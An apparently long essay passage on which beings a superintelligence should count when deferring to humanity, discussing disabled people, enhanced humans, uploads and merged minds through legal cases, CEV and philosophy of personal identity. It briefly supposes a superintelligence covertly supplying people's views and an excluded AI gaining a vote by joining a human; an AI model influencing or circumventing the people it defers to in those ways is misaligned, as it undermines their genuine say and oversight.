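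Other things being equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with more advanced minds, but this mattered more for animals than for humans. Many also thought that every creature should favor its own species, which resembles Williams's question about whose side one is on. Others thought that humans simply have greater value.

The results are some evidence against Kagan's claim that most people are modal personists and not speciesists. If two species have equal minds, their typical members don't differ in what they could have been, but participants still preferred humans. Participants may not have fully accepted the premise of equal minds, since it is hard to imagine an animal as a person's mental equal, and some were probably thinking of real animals.

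Popularity doesn't show that the preference is justified. Lloyd suggests that people value human pain more partly because they find it harder to imagine being a dog. When he compares a person and a dog who stub their toes equally painfully and forget about it at once, he doesn't think the human's pain matters more. Matti Wilks, Caviola and colleagues found in 2021 that children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one person, while almost all adults would save one person over a hundred dogs. This suggests that people learn much of the preference as they grow up. The preference still gives builders a practical reason to include disabled humans, because a superintelligence that left them out would offend a conviction that most people hold very firmly.

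### Voting rights in court

Governments have already had to decide whether people with mental disabilities may take part in collective choices. The main treaty is the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Article 12 gives disabled people the same legal capacity as others, meaning the same power to make decisions that the law recognizes, and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. Article 29 guarantees their political rights, including the right to vote, and lets them choose someone to help them vote.

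Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man with manic depression, was under partial guardianship, so a guardian handled some of his affairs. In 2006 he found that he wasn't on the electoral register, because Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in his favor in 2010. It accepted that a state may want voters to be able to assess the consequences of their decisions, but held that Hungary couldn't take the vote from a whole class of people without looking at each person's abilities.

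Hungary then changed its rules so that judges would decide case by case. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), six people with intellectual disabilities who had lost their votes complained to the committee of experts that monitors the disability convention. The committee went further than the court, finding that Article 29 has no exception for any group of disabled people, so taking away the vote because of a disability is discrimination even after an individual assessment. This finding doesn't strictly bind states, but it is the clearest rejection of capacity tests by any international body.

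In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to one against a mother who had challenged the removal of her disabled daughter's right to vote. She had asked Spanish judges to extend her guardianship over her adult daughter without removing that right. The judges removed it because they concluded that the daughter was easily influenced and didn't understand the consequences of voting. The mother objected that nobody examines other voters for these weaknesses. By the time of the European ruling, the daughter could vote again, because Spain had restored the right in 2018 to about 100,000 people in her position.

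The European court in effect applies a personhood test with a low threshold and examines each person individually, while the committee presumes that every adult citizen qualifies. The committee's rule seems better for listing members of a constituency, because mistakenly adding one poorly informed vote to billions does less harm than taking away someone's only say. The mother's objection is also good, since many ordinary voters would fail if a judge questioned them. But the committee's rule settles only who may vote. If Anna had a ballot paper and a helper of her choice, the helper would still have no preference from her to record.

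### Following someone who cannot state a choice

In *The Capabilities of People with Cognitive Disabilities* (2009), Nussbaum argues that when someone's disability is so profound that no amount of help would let her vote, a guardian should vote on her behalf, because otherwise the political system counts her interests for nothing. A guardian who knows her is likely to notice if a policy would close her day center. But in practice this gives the guardian two votes, and most democracies don't give parents extra votes for their children, although children's interests are just as real. Also, a guardian may know which day center she likes but be unable to represent her opinion on settling other planets, because she wouldn't have one.

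Supported decision-making leaves the choice with the disabled person. Helpers explain the options in pictures or simple words, allow plenty of time, and learn to read gestures. This works well for many people whom courts used to treat as incapable, and builders should prefer it wherever someone has a view to express. The danger is that the helper supplies the view. In facilitated communication, a helper steadied a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, and fluent sentences often appeared. When researchers in the early 1990s showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers matched the helper's picture. Most helpers did not know they were writing the messages. A superintelligence would be far more persuasive than a human helper, and its influence might be much harder to detect.

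CEV doesn't rely on stated choices, so it looks well suited to people who can't make them. But Yudkowsky worries that infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might lack the "moral and social complexity to want to be rescued" if each were extrapolated alone. He raises this while explaining why the AI shouldn't simply give each individual their own extrapolated wish. The idea that infants should become adults comes from genes and parents, not from the mind of a six-month-old. An AI that looked only at that mind might produce a strange, clever super-infant.

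He says humanity might decide to let such minds go their own way, give them private universes, or require any mind outside an acceptable range to grow into that range before choosing for itself, as a six-year-old might have to become eighteen first. He suspects that most extrapolated volitions would refuse to divert infants from becoming human, but he leaves the decision to the majority. Requiring growth may seem harmless for a six-year-old, but for a disabled adult it would amount to a compulsory cure, and many disabled people don't regard their disabilities as something to cure.

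The extrapolated will of someone with Alzheimer's disease could quite plausibly still be their own, because the AI can start from what they used to want. Past and present attitudes may conflict, as when a man who always said he would hate to depend on others now seems content in a nursing home, but both are recognizably his. An infant has no earlier self, and her future self depends heavily on who brings her up, so her extrapolation would have a great deal of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

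Anna has neither an earlier self nor an expected later one. To attribute to her a view about the next century, the AI would have to imagine repairing her genome and raising her again. Different repairs and childhoods would produce different women, and nothing about Anna favors one over the others. The distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, would be enormous, because nobody could explain any of these women's opinions to Anna. He also thinks that someone helping a friend should normally stop extrapolating when the friend would no longer readily agree, although he recognizes an exception for parents and children.

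McMahan's work on enhancement helps explain what has gone wrong. Some theories of identity imply that giving a radically limited adult normal capacities would replace her with someone else. He thinks she would survive, but would have only a weak interest in the change for her own sake, because her life before and after would have so little psychological connection. He thinks there is still a strong reason to bring about the better life, but an impersonal one, like the reason to wait and have a healthier child instead of a sick one now. If he is right, the women the AI imagined might all be Anna and still have hardly more authority to speak for her than a stranger, so an AI that picked one and followed her would mostly be following its own choice.

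Extrapolation works much better for decisions about Anna's own life. If she pushes away a bitter medicine that would stop her earache, the AI can reasonably conclude, without inventing a new Anna, that she wants the pain to stop, just as Fred wants the diamond and not box A.

On questions beyond Anna's own life, the remaining possibility is to protect her without giving her a vote. The members of the constituency would decide, but within limits that keep them from sacrificing her interests. McMahan suggests a standard that could serve here, though he proposes it as a principle of equality and not for AI. Under this standard, radically limited people should do as well, relative to what is possible for them, as other people do relative to what is possible for others. This is more realistic than trying to make Anna as well off as everyone else, but it might be too easy to satisfy, since a government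 could claim that very little was possible for her.

Protection has a poor record, because the institutions that neglected and abused disabled people usually claimed to be caring for them. If a majority can repeal the limits on how it treats Anna, she depends on its goodwill, as animals do under CEV. Limits that no vote can remove raise other problems, which any scheme with two classes of beings has to face. Still, a guardian's single vote among eight billion would almost never change an outcome. A firm rule against voting away Anna's food, company or pain relief would do more for her and would also protect her from a bad guardian.

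## Radically enhanced people

Anna has too little foresight to pass the personhood test. Radically enhanced people might have more foresight than anyone alive today, and bodies that biologists would hesitate to call human. No such people exist yet, but some of the necessary techniques exist in early form.

### What is possible now

To change the genes in every cell of a person's body, a technician has to edit the embryo in its first days, which is possible only during in vitro fertilization. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, says that CRISPR, the usual tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, is still too unreliable for embryos that will become children. She thinks this may take many years to change, partly because clinical trials would be hard to run. Editing someone who has already been born reaches only some of their cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia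 treated a baby's rare metabolic disorder by editing cells in his liver, which should not affect any children he later has.

In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Kornienko describes a worldwide ban on heritable editing. This may slightly overstate the ban's reach, since the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), which defends such bans, counted them in a little over 50 nations. Of these, 29 had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine. According to *germline engineering and human rights*, the convention forbids changes that would affect descendants even when the aim is to prevent a fatal disease.

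Adding whole chromosomes is further off. People are sometimes born with an extra one, such as the third copy of chromosome 21 that causes Down syndrome. Researchers have also built small artificial chromosomes in cultured human cells, and mice have passed some of them on to their young. There is no public record of a person born with an artificial chromosome.

Brain implants are already in use, but so far they mostly restore abilities that people have lost. When *Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) described Elon Musk's company Neuralink, the company had demonstrated its device in a pig. Since then, people with paralysis have used its implants to move a cursor by thinking. An implant that makes a healthy person much more intelligent is still speculative, and so is everything that follows.

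### An extra pair of chromosomes

Humans normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. Suppose a clinic adds a 24th pair to a few thousand embryos, carrying genes that protect against cancer. The children grow up healthy and otherwise ordinary, except that they can have fertile children only with one another. This barrier is an assumption. In reality, a carrier and a non-carrier would have a child with 47 chromosomes, one of them unmatched, which often reduces fertility but doesn't always end it. Some women with Down syndrome, for example, have had children.

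The stipulation matters because a new human species would otherwise be very hard to make. Kornienko points out that any two living people differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, and that a living person and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. She thinks enhancement could not produce anywhere near 6 million differences. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated roughly 500,000 years ago, yet the two groups were still having fertile children together about 50,000 years ago. She concludes that a separate species could arise only if somebody strictly controlled who had children with whom. The extra pair of chromosomes would separate the species without such control.

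Ines carries an extra pair of chromosomes, and her sister Clara, whom their parents conceived in the ordinary way, does not. If a species is an interbreeding population, Ines belongs to a different one from Clara and their parents. That definition counts their infertile uncle as human because he was born into the human population, but it excludes Ines, even though she could have children. Definitions based on lineage would probably include Ines, because a single generation is hardly a lineage, but exclude her great-grandchildren. If a species is only a cluster of traits, Ines has almost all of the human ones.

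Biologists also disagree about what happens to the original species. The German entomologist Willi Hennig held that when a species splits in two, the parent species ceases to exist and both branches are new species. By that convention, Clara would no longer belong to *Homo sapiens* either, and a superintelligence that deferred to the species would have nobody left to follow. No sensible builder would intend this, but a standing rule could lead to it, depending on which biologist's definition it used.

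The descent test includes Ines because her parents are members, and it includes all her descendants whether the rule requires one human parent or two. The personhood test includes her, like Clara, because she has plans and opinions. If the extra genes also improved her reasoning, she would have one vote under a threshold but more than one under a sliding scale.

The species test handles this case worst. It seems absurd that Ines should lose her say in the future because of whom she can have children with. A defender could use the everyday idea of a human being instead, which covers her as clearly as it covers Savulescu's silicon neighbors, but the test would again become less precise. The problem is smaller for a list made on one date, because the builders can include Ines if she is alive that day.

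### Change too slow to notice

A lineage could also leave the species gradually. Suppose each generation differs from the one before by a thousandth of the difference that would prevent fertile children, and these differences add up. Every generation could have had fertile children with the one before, but generation 1,000 could not have had them with generation 0.

Suppose someone proposes that generation *k* is the first outside the species. Generation *k* − 1 is still inside, yet the two differ by only a thousandth of the difference that would make them separate species. This is true for every *k*, so nothing in the change itself marks where membership ends. Builders could instead measure every generation against the founders, which would include generation 999 and exclude generation 1,000. But if they had chosen founders from generation 500, the line would fall at generation 1,500. The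 date chosen for the founders would therefore decide which generation is the first to be excluded, even though its members are nearly identical to their parents.

A similar pattern occurs across distance instead of time. Salamanders of the genus *Ensatina* live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighboring populations interbreed most of the way around the ring, but the two that meet at its southern end mostly do not.

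A thousand ordinary generations would take about 25,000 years. Enhancement could be much faster, and people might accept each step without choosing the result. *Weak transhumanism* argues that moderate enhancements can lead to radical ones even if no single step is radical.

The descent test never excludes anyone in a lineage that changes over generations, which is both its advantage and its weakness. If a family's descendants gradually gave up language and plans in exchange for permanent contentment, they would still be members, and builders could not exclude them without adding another test. The personhood test would eventually exclude them, but it couldn't identify the generation in which their wants became too simple. The personhood test would never have a reason to exclude a lineage that became more intelligent, and the concern in that case is about the people who were not enhanced.

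### The case for a species boundary

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, propose an international treaty that would prevent a lineage like Ines's from starting. It would outlaw pregnancies begun by cloning or with deliberately altered genes. They want both treated as crimes against humanity, mainly because two human species might fight. They predict that the new species would regard ordinary people as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might expect this and attack first, so mutual fear could start a war even if neither side were unusually wicked.

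The American political theorist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that something unique about the human race entitles every member to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He calls it "Factor X" and warns that people who deny it are on "a very perilous path". Factor X would be a good way to define a constituency. If every human had it and nobody had more of it than anyone else, Anna would count as much as a professor and nobody would need to take a test. But builders would have to know whether Ines had it, and they can't program a superintelligence to look for a quality nobody can describe.

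*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers both arguments. Bostrom separates dignity as a right to basic respect from dignity as a kind of excellence, and sees no reason why "posthumans", people with capacities far beyond today's, couldn't have both. A hunter-gatherer might already consider people who fly in aircraft and live to eighty posthuman, but those people haven't lost their moral status. Bostrom locates dignity in what someone is and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". This counts against the descent test as well as the species test.

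On violence, Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of people could band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. Laws already protect weak people from strong ones, and he expects enhanced people to form a continuum that overlaps with everyone else rather than a separate group. Height is a rather easy example, since being tall doesn't help anyone outwit the police. Bostrom allows that a being able to take over the planet would be a different matter, and says whoever made one would have to ensure it had humane inclinations.

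The only precedent is the encounter between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Kornienko reports no substantial evidence that *Homo sapiens* killed Neanderthals on a large scale. Neanderthals seem to have adapted less well to a changing climate, lost the competition for resources and partly merged with the newcomers. This is some evidence against the prediction of genocide, but it isn't very reassuring, because the Neanderthals still disappeared.

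Bostrom thinks Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that giving it to new people takes it from others. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and people who are not white, which suggests that it isn't fixed. This is a good argument about respect, but it doesn't apply to votes. If 8 billion unenhanced people share a decision equally and 2 billion enhanced people join them, the unenhanced people's share of the vote falls from 100% to 80%. Earlier extensions of the vote also diluted existing voters' shares and were still right, so dilution isn't a decisive objection, but existing members do lose some influence when the constituency grows.

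Bostrom also sets aside fetuses, the brain-dead and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease as cases to decide separately. But he attributes to Fukuyama a fear that infants and people with cognitive disabilities would lose status once humanity stopped being the standard. If dignity depends on what someone is and could become, Anna has reason to share that fear, and Bostrom's argument supports including Ines better than it supports keeping Anna.

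### A status above persons

Bostrom asks only that posthumans have the same basic dignity as humans. Some philosophers have considered whether they might deserve more.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would raise a person's moral status. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats a person as a being who can reason about what to do and can take part in holding others, and being held, accountable. He thinks these abilities set a threshold, and that improving them beyond it makes no difference to someone's status. The position resembles Rawls's range property.

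Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that a threshold needn't be the last one. A language school might put everyone with a moderate amount of Spanish in the intermediate class, where differences in ability are too small to matter, and put a much better student in the advanced class. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, Agar calls a threshold weak if there is another above it and strong if there isn't. Today's equality among persons is compatible with either kind, because everyone alive might be in the equivalent of the intermediate class.

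Agar then has to explain what a higher status would be, since many people think persons are already inviolable. He borrows McMahan's answer that inviolability comes in degrees. For example, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop an accident that would destroy a town. If saving a thousand lives would justify killing one ordinary person, perhaps it would take a million to justify killing a "post-person", Agar's term for a being with the higher status.

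Buchanan's most serious objection is that nobody can describe what would qualify someone for this status. Agar thinks people should expect this. If the qualification is a form of reasoning, anyone who really understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore qualify. Similarly, someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. Ordinary people would have to accept the judgement of sincere beings cleverer than they are. Agar says he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 in this way, although it still seems absurd to him.

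Agar also offers an inductive argument for levels of moral status above that of persons. Many philosophers think that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Proficiency in English has an upper limit, but practical reasoning, like mathematics, seems to have none. Since there are three levels of moral status in the small range of abilities that people have observed, Agar thinks it unlikely that there are no more levels in the unlimited range above it.

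Agar generalizes from only three cases, rocks, sheep and persons, and the steps between them differ in kind from the one he predicts. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can give reasons, which sheep can't do as far as anyone knows. A post-person, as described, would only be better at giving reasons. Agar can consistently answer that the real difference is something nobody can describe yet, but then ordinary people have no way to check it. His appeal to cleverer judges is also awkward because they would be ruling on their own rank. Their sincerity wouldn't settle the matter, since George Ten was sincere too.

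Agar thinks post-persons are possible but argues that it would be wrong to create them, even assuming that they would behave with perfect justice. People think it is permissible to experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for Parkinson's disease, and would not treat a monkey before a human patient. Post-persons might be equally entitled to use ordinary people, who could complain only about whoever had created beings with such strong claims.

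Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that higher status is possible but rejects this conclusion. Humans have made monkeys worse off partly by mistreating them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. Perfectly just beings might also owe compensation for any harm they did. Douglas adds that post-persons' lives could be good enough to outweigh the harm, and that people who became post-persons would benefit themselves. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world of only animals. It isn't clear that adding them would be wrong, even though the animals would suffer for it.

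The observer may be entitled to weigh those lives impartially, but a superintelligence that defers to humanity is supposed to follow the people who already exist. Those people may refuse a future in which others may use them as people use monkeys, even if an impartial judge would prefer it.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that enhancement could lower a person's moral status rather than raise it. This makes more sense if status depends partly on how much protection someone needs, since a person who couldn't fall ill or panic would need less. David DeGrazia tentatively prefers a model without levels of moral status. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, explains that this model gives all beings with feelings the same status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests.

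### How much an enhanced vote would weigh

If Buchanan is right, Ines has one vote however clever she becomes. If Agar is right, that doesn't mean she should have more, because he defines status by how others must treat someone, which is a matter of political patiency. A post-person could have stronger protection against being sacrificed and still have one vote.

Builders should keep the two apart because a small minority could otherwise outvote everyone else. Suppose 1% of 8 billion people are post-persons and each of their votes counts 100 times. Those 80 million people would have 8 billion votes, enough to outvote the other 7.92 billion people. Weighting votes by interests, as someone might propose on DeGrazia's model, could have a similar effect, since a person who expects to live for ten thousand years could claim to have far more at stake.

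Improving people's moral character instead of their intelligence raises the same problem, because if some people really were fairer and kinder than others, it would be tempting to give them more say. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns that debating such enhancement could revive dangerous ideas that people's moral faculties are naturally unequal.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) makes things easier in one way, because Ines's knowledge gives her no special authority. The AI is supposed to give Clara's extrapolated self the same knowledge. If only better minds can understand what a higher status would be, the extrapolated Clara might be able to say whether it exists, and Ines wouldn't have to judge her own case.

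But CEV as Yudkowsky first described it also favors strong, clear wishes over muddled ones. Enhanced people might well have clearer and steadier wishes than everyone else, which could give them influence out of proportion to their numbers even without extra votes. Extrapolation might remove this advantage by making everyone's wishes equally clear, but it is hard to know in advance whether it would.

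### When the standard rises

Enhanced people could lose out. Blodgett-Ford, a lawyer, expects voters would try to exclude people so heavily modified that others no longer saw them as human. She mentions Dennis Avner, an American who had himself altered to look like a cat. None of the three tests would exclude Avner, so this danger comes mostly from prejudice about appearance. Unenhanced people could also lose out, even without any hostility toward them, and she describes three ways this could happen.

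- If most voters had brain implants, officials might collect votes through them and let other methods decay. Something similar already happens to disabled voters. A 2020 audit found that more than 40 American states had applications for absentee ballots that weren't fully accessible to people with visual impairments and other disabilities.
- Enhanced people might develop languages that nobody else could learn, and then use them for official business.
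- Ballots might become too long and complicated for an unenhanced person to follow. If most voters could look up the background instantly, officials might leave the summary off the ballot to save money, and some people wouldn't even know what they were voting on.

None of these changes would formally take away anyone's vote. A superintelligence could reduce the problem by explaining each question in words that unenhanced people understand, but like any helper, it could then supply the answer.

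Unenhanced people risk formal exclusion mainly under the personhood test, because the species and descent tests count them as human however much others change. They would still pass the personhood test if the required capacities stayed the same, since they would still have plans and opinions. But people tend to define competence by what is normal around them. If nearly everyone could plan two centuries ahead, someone who could plan only twenty years ahead might look to them much as Anna looks to people now. They could sincerely conclude that such a person had no real view about the long-term future, and that a guardian should protect her interests instead.

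Blodgett-Ford would solve this by dropping humanity as a condition. She rewrites the article on elections in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights so that government rests on the will of "all beings" instead of "the people", and she counts anything living or conscious as a being. This protects unenhanced people, but it also includes trees and bacteria, which have no will to follow. She suggests that representatives could vote for beings that can't vote directly, but this would give enormous influence to those representing bacteria.

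Blodgett-Ford more usefully argues that a voting system isn't legitimate for people who had no part in designing it, whether they are more or less enhanced than its designers. Only unenhanced people are available now to design the first rules. They could define the required capacities in absolute terms, such as being able to want something for next year, and forbid later members from raising the requirements. But enhanced people would have had no part in that decision, so by her argument they would be entitled to reopen it.

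## Uploaded people and people merged with machines

Ines has an extra pair of chromosomes, but she has a living body, two parents and a birthday. An upload would have a particular person's memories and opinions but no body. Builders of a superintelligence would have to decide whether it is still that person, whether it belongs to humanity in its own right, and how many times to count it if it is copied. Nobody has uploaded a person, and animal research shows how much more that would require.

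### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation matches the brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. A superintelligence that deferred to the diary model would be following made-up answers on matters the diary left out, so only an emulation could be an upload in the relevant sense.

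To emulate a brain, researchers would record its activity while the person is alive, then preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and trace the wiring. They would then build a computer model that fits both sets of data. The slicing destroys the brain, so nobody could survive being scanned with present methods. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

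Wiring maps, which biologists call connectomes, have advanced faster. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of 166,700 neurons, the largest of any whole brain so far, which took 44 person-years of labor. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece anyone has mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked 104 of them.

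In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the startup Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His company had taken the map of a female fly's brain, applied a simple model of how neurons fire, and connected the result to a simulated body that walked, cleaned its head and ate. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), a Russian account of the demonstration, reports that only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts between cells came from the measured brain. Machine learning predicted which chemical each connection uses, and every neuron has the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of each cell. When the scientists who built the neuron model stimulated its sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on living flies confirmed some, but not all,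 of the model's other predictions.

Andregg also claimed 91% behavioral accuracy and said he believed the fly was conscious in a limited way. *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (Phonandroid, 2026) reports that neuroscientists found the company's blog post too thin to support such claims. Hobbyists later used the male map to build their own virtual flies, including one that seemed to play a rhythm game. The fly's creator said it was overtrained on one track and didn't generalize to others. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed these projects and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

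These models would be poor uploads even of a fly. A connectome doesn't record how strong the signal at each contact is or how learning changes it, so much of what that particular fly had learned is probably missing. Larger models are even less like copies of individuals. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, built from databases of cell types and connections rather than one mouse's wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a new Stanford project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The model won't be a copy of any one of their brains, although its creators call it a digital twin of the human brain.

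The estimated cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by an author of a long study of brain emulation, now estimates about five years and $100 million. It predicts the first human brain on a computer within decades, but not within a few years. If superintelligence comes first, a list of who counts as human made at its activation wouldn't include any uploads. But a superintelligence could presumably speed up this research, so a standing rule for who counts would soon have to cover them.

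### Whether the upload is the same person

Suppose that Ruth pays a clinic to slice and scan her brain and run a model of it. The model remembers her wedding and says that it is Ruth. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives one argument that such a model would be the original person and one that it would not.

The argument against survival starts with a better scanner that doesn't harm Ruth. She gets up from the table while the upload starts running in another building. The upload can't be Ruth, because Ruth is still in the clinic. If the clinic had destroyed her brain, the upload would have been exactly the same, so it seems the upload wouldn't have been Ruth then either.

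In the argument for survival, a surgeon replaces Ruth's brain gradually, swapping 1% of it each month for circuits that do the same job. Ruth surely survives the first month, and no later month looks any different, so after 100 months she should still be there with no biological brain left. The surgeon could also work faster, replacing 1% an hour or 1% a second. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive the gradual procedure, and much less sure about a sudden scan. He also thinks the circuits would keep Ruth conscious, since otherwise her experience would fade or vanish while she kept insisting that nothing had changed.

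This argument is stronger than the similar one about slowly changing generations. Being able to have children together doesn't carry over through a series of steps, but being the same person does, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who thinks Ruth is gone after 100 months has to say either that she died in one particular month or that sometimes there is no definite answer to whether someone is the same person.

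The American philosopher Eric Olson would reject the sudden scan for a different reason. In *The Human Animal* (1997) he argues that people are animals. The human animal sitting in Ruth's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth were something other than this animal, two beings would be thinking her thoughts. It is much simpler to say she is the animal. An animal can't be sent through a cable, so when the clinic destroys Ruth's brain and her body dies, she dies too, however well the model imitates her. Someone who shares this view could perhaps accept that a living body with some artificial brain parts is still Ruth, but not that a program in a data center is Ruth.

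The philosopher Derek Parfit answered this argument in "We Are Not Human Beings" (2012) by saying that the animal thinks only because one part of it does, roughly as a car is loud because its horn is. On his view, Ruth is that conscious, controlling part, which is why most people expect someone to go where their brain goes in a transplant. Taken literally, the title means that the species test admits the animals that people are parts of, rather than the people themselves. This makes little practical difference as long as each animal contains one person.

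Parfit's answer doesn't by itself cover the upload, since a copy of the thinking part isn't that part. It has to be combined with his earlier claim, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that identity isn't what matters. He imagines a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but damages his heart so that he will die in a few days. He thinks this should be almost as good for him as ordinary survival, because someone with his memories, plans and character will go on living. Ruth could see her upload the same way without believing that it will be her.

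In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, 54% of those who answered the question about uploading chose or leaned toward the view that the person dies, and 27% toward the view that the person survives. For teletransportation, which rebuilds the body from new matter, the split was 40% for death and 35% for survival. The difference suggests that some respondents object to running a person on a computer as well as to copying them. Others may hold that people survive if their psychology continues, but doubt that a program would have one.

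Builders don't have to settle this dispute for every purpose. If the upload is Ruth, it can take her existing place on a list. If it isn't, it could still belong as a new person, as her daughter would.

### Applying the tests to Ruth's upload

The species test excludes the upload even if it is Ruth, because a destructive scan leaves no living organism. A defender of the test can say that it treats her like everyone else who has died.

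Under the descent test, the result depends on whether Chalmers or Olson is right. If the upload is Ruth, it has her human parents and keeps her membership. If it is a new being, it has no parents and fails the requirement that a member grow from a living cell. Only someone who regards copying as a kind of birth, like the host at the Silicon Valley dinner, could admit it as Ruth's child.

This can create an incentive to kill the original. If Ruth survives the upload, there are two beings who can't both be Ruth, and the woman in the clinic has the better claim. So the descent test would include the upload if the clinic killed her and exclude the same upload, with the same memories, if it let her go home. Builders could remove that incentive by ruling that uploads never inherit a place, or always do, but neither rule would be based on descent.

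The personhood test doesn't depend on whether the upload is Ruth. If the upload has plans and a view of the future, it counts, and if Ruth is also alive, they both count. Tooley's version also requires consciousness, and nobody knows how to check whether an upload is conscious.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, borrow two principles from an earlier paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence makes a difference to their moral status. These principles count directly against the species and descent tests. But they apply only if the upload has the same experience as Ruth, which a skeptic denies, and they concern moral status, which doesn't automatically bring a vote.

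Wrongly treating a single upload of Ruth as conscious would do little harm. If the program feels nothing but still reproduces her wishes accurately, a superintelligence that follows it is doing something like carrying out her will. Excluding a conscious Ruth because of what she is made of would be much worse, so when each person has only one upload, it seems better to err on the side of counting it.

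### Increasing shares of machine thinking

Today's brain implants read signals from the brain but don't think for it. Suppose Victor has a stroke and a future implant does a tenth of his thinking. As he ages, machines do half of it, then 99%, and finally all of it, while his body keeps breathing and digesting.

All three tests include Victor at 10% and 50%. The species and descent tests also include him at 100%, because his body is a living human organism that grew from a human cell. If his heart then stops but the machines keep running, the species test excludes him, although his thinking has not changed. Under the descent test, his status again depends on whether he is the same person. The personhood test includes him throughout, provided the machines preserve his will.

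Builders would struggle to apply a limit such as requiring at least half of a person's thinking to be biological, because there is no good way to measure the share. If they counted calculations, a man who asks a fast computer one question a day would be almost entirely machine. If they counted replaced brain cells, a person whose choices were all controlled by a small chip would be almost entirely biological. It would make more sense to ask what the person would still want if the machines were switched off. That could be a fair test if machines did 10% of the thinking, but at 99% it would be like removing most of someone's brain and then asking what they want.

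Where the machines came from seems to matter more than how much they do. If they copied the work of Victor's own neurons, his opinions are as much his as ever. If a company supplied a ready-made system with aims of its own, Victor's vote might really be the system's, just as the messages typed in facilitated communication were really the helper's. An AI excluded by the species test could gain a vote this way by joining itself to a willing human. The test is unlikely to prevent this because it checks only the body, but it does limit the damage, since each body still has one vote.

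Having a high share of their thinking run on machines also makes a person easier to copy. If 99% of Victor's thinking runs on machines, technicians can duplicate that 99% and run it elsewhere without his remaining brain tissue. A rule that treated merged people as ordinary members of humanity and uploads as outsiders would have to specify whether this nearly complete copy was Victor's spare equipment or another person.

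### What current statutes cover

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, but their legislators had chatbots and rivers in mind rather than uploaded people. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognize the legal personhood of a longer list of things, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water and plants.

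It isn't obvious that "artificial intelligence" covers an upload. Ruth's intelligence developed in the ordinary way, and the clinic just moved or copied it. Her lawyer could argue that only the hardware is artificial. The state could answer that a program running on a computer is the plainest example of artificial intelligence, or that the computer is an inanimate object. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would make the state's case much easier because it defines AI to include software or machines that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions.

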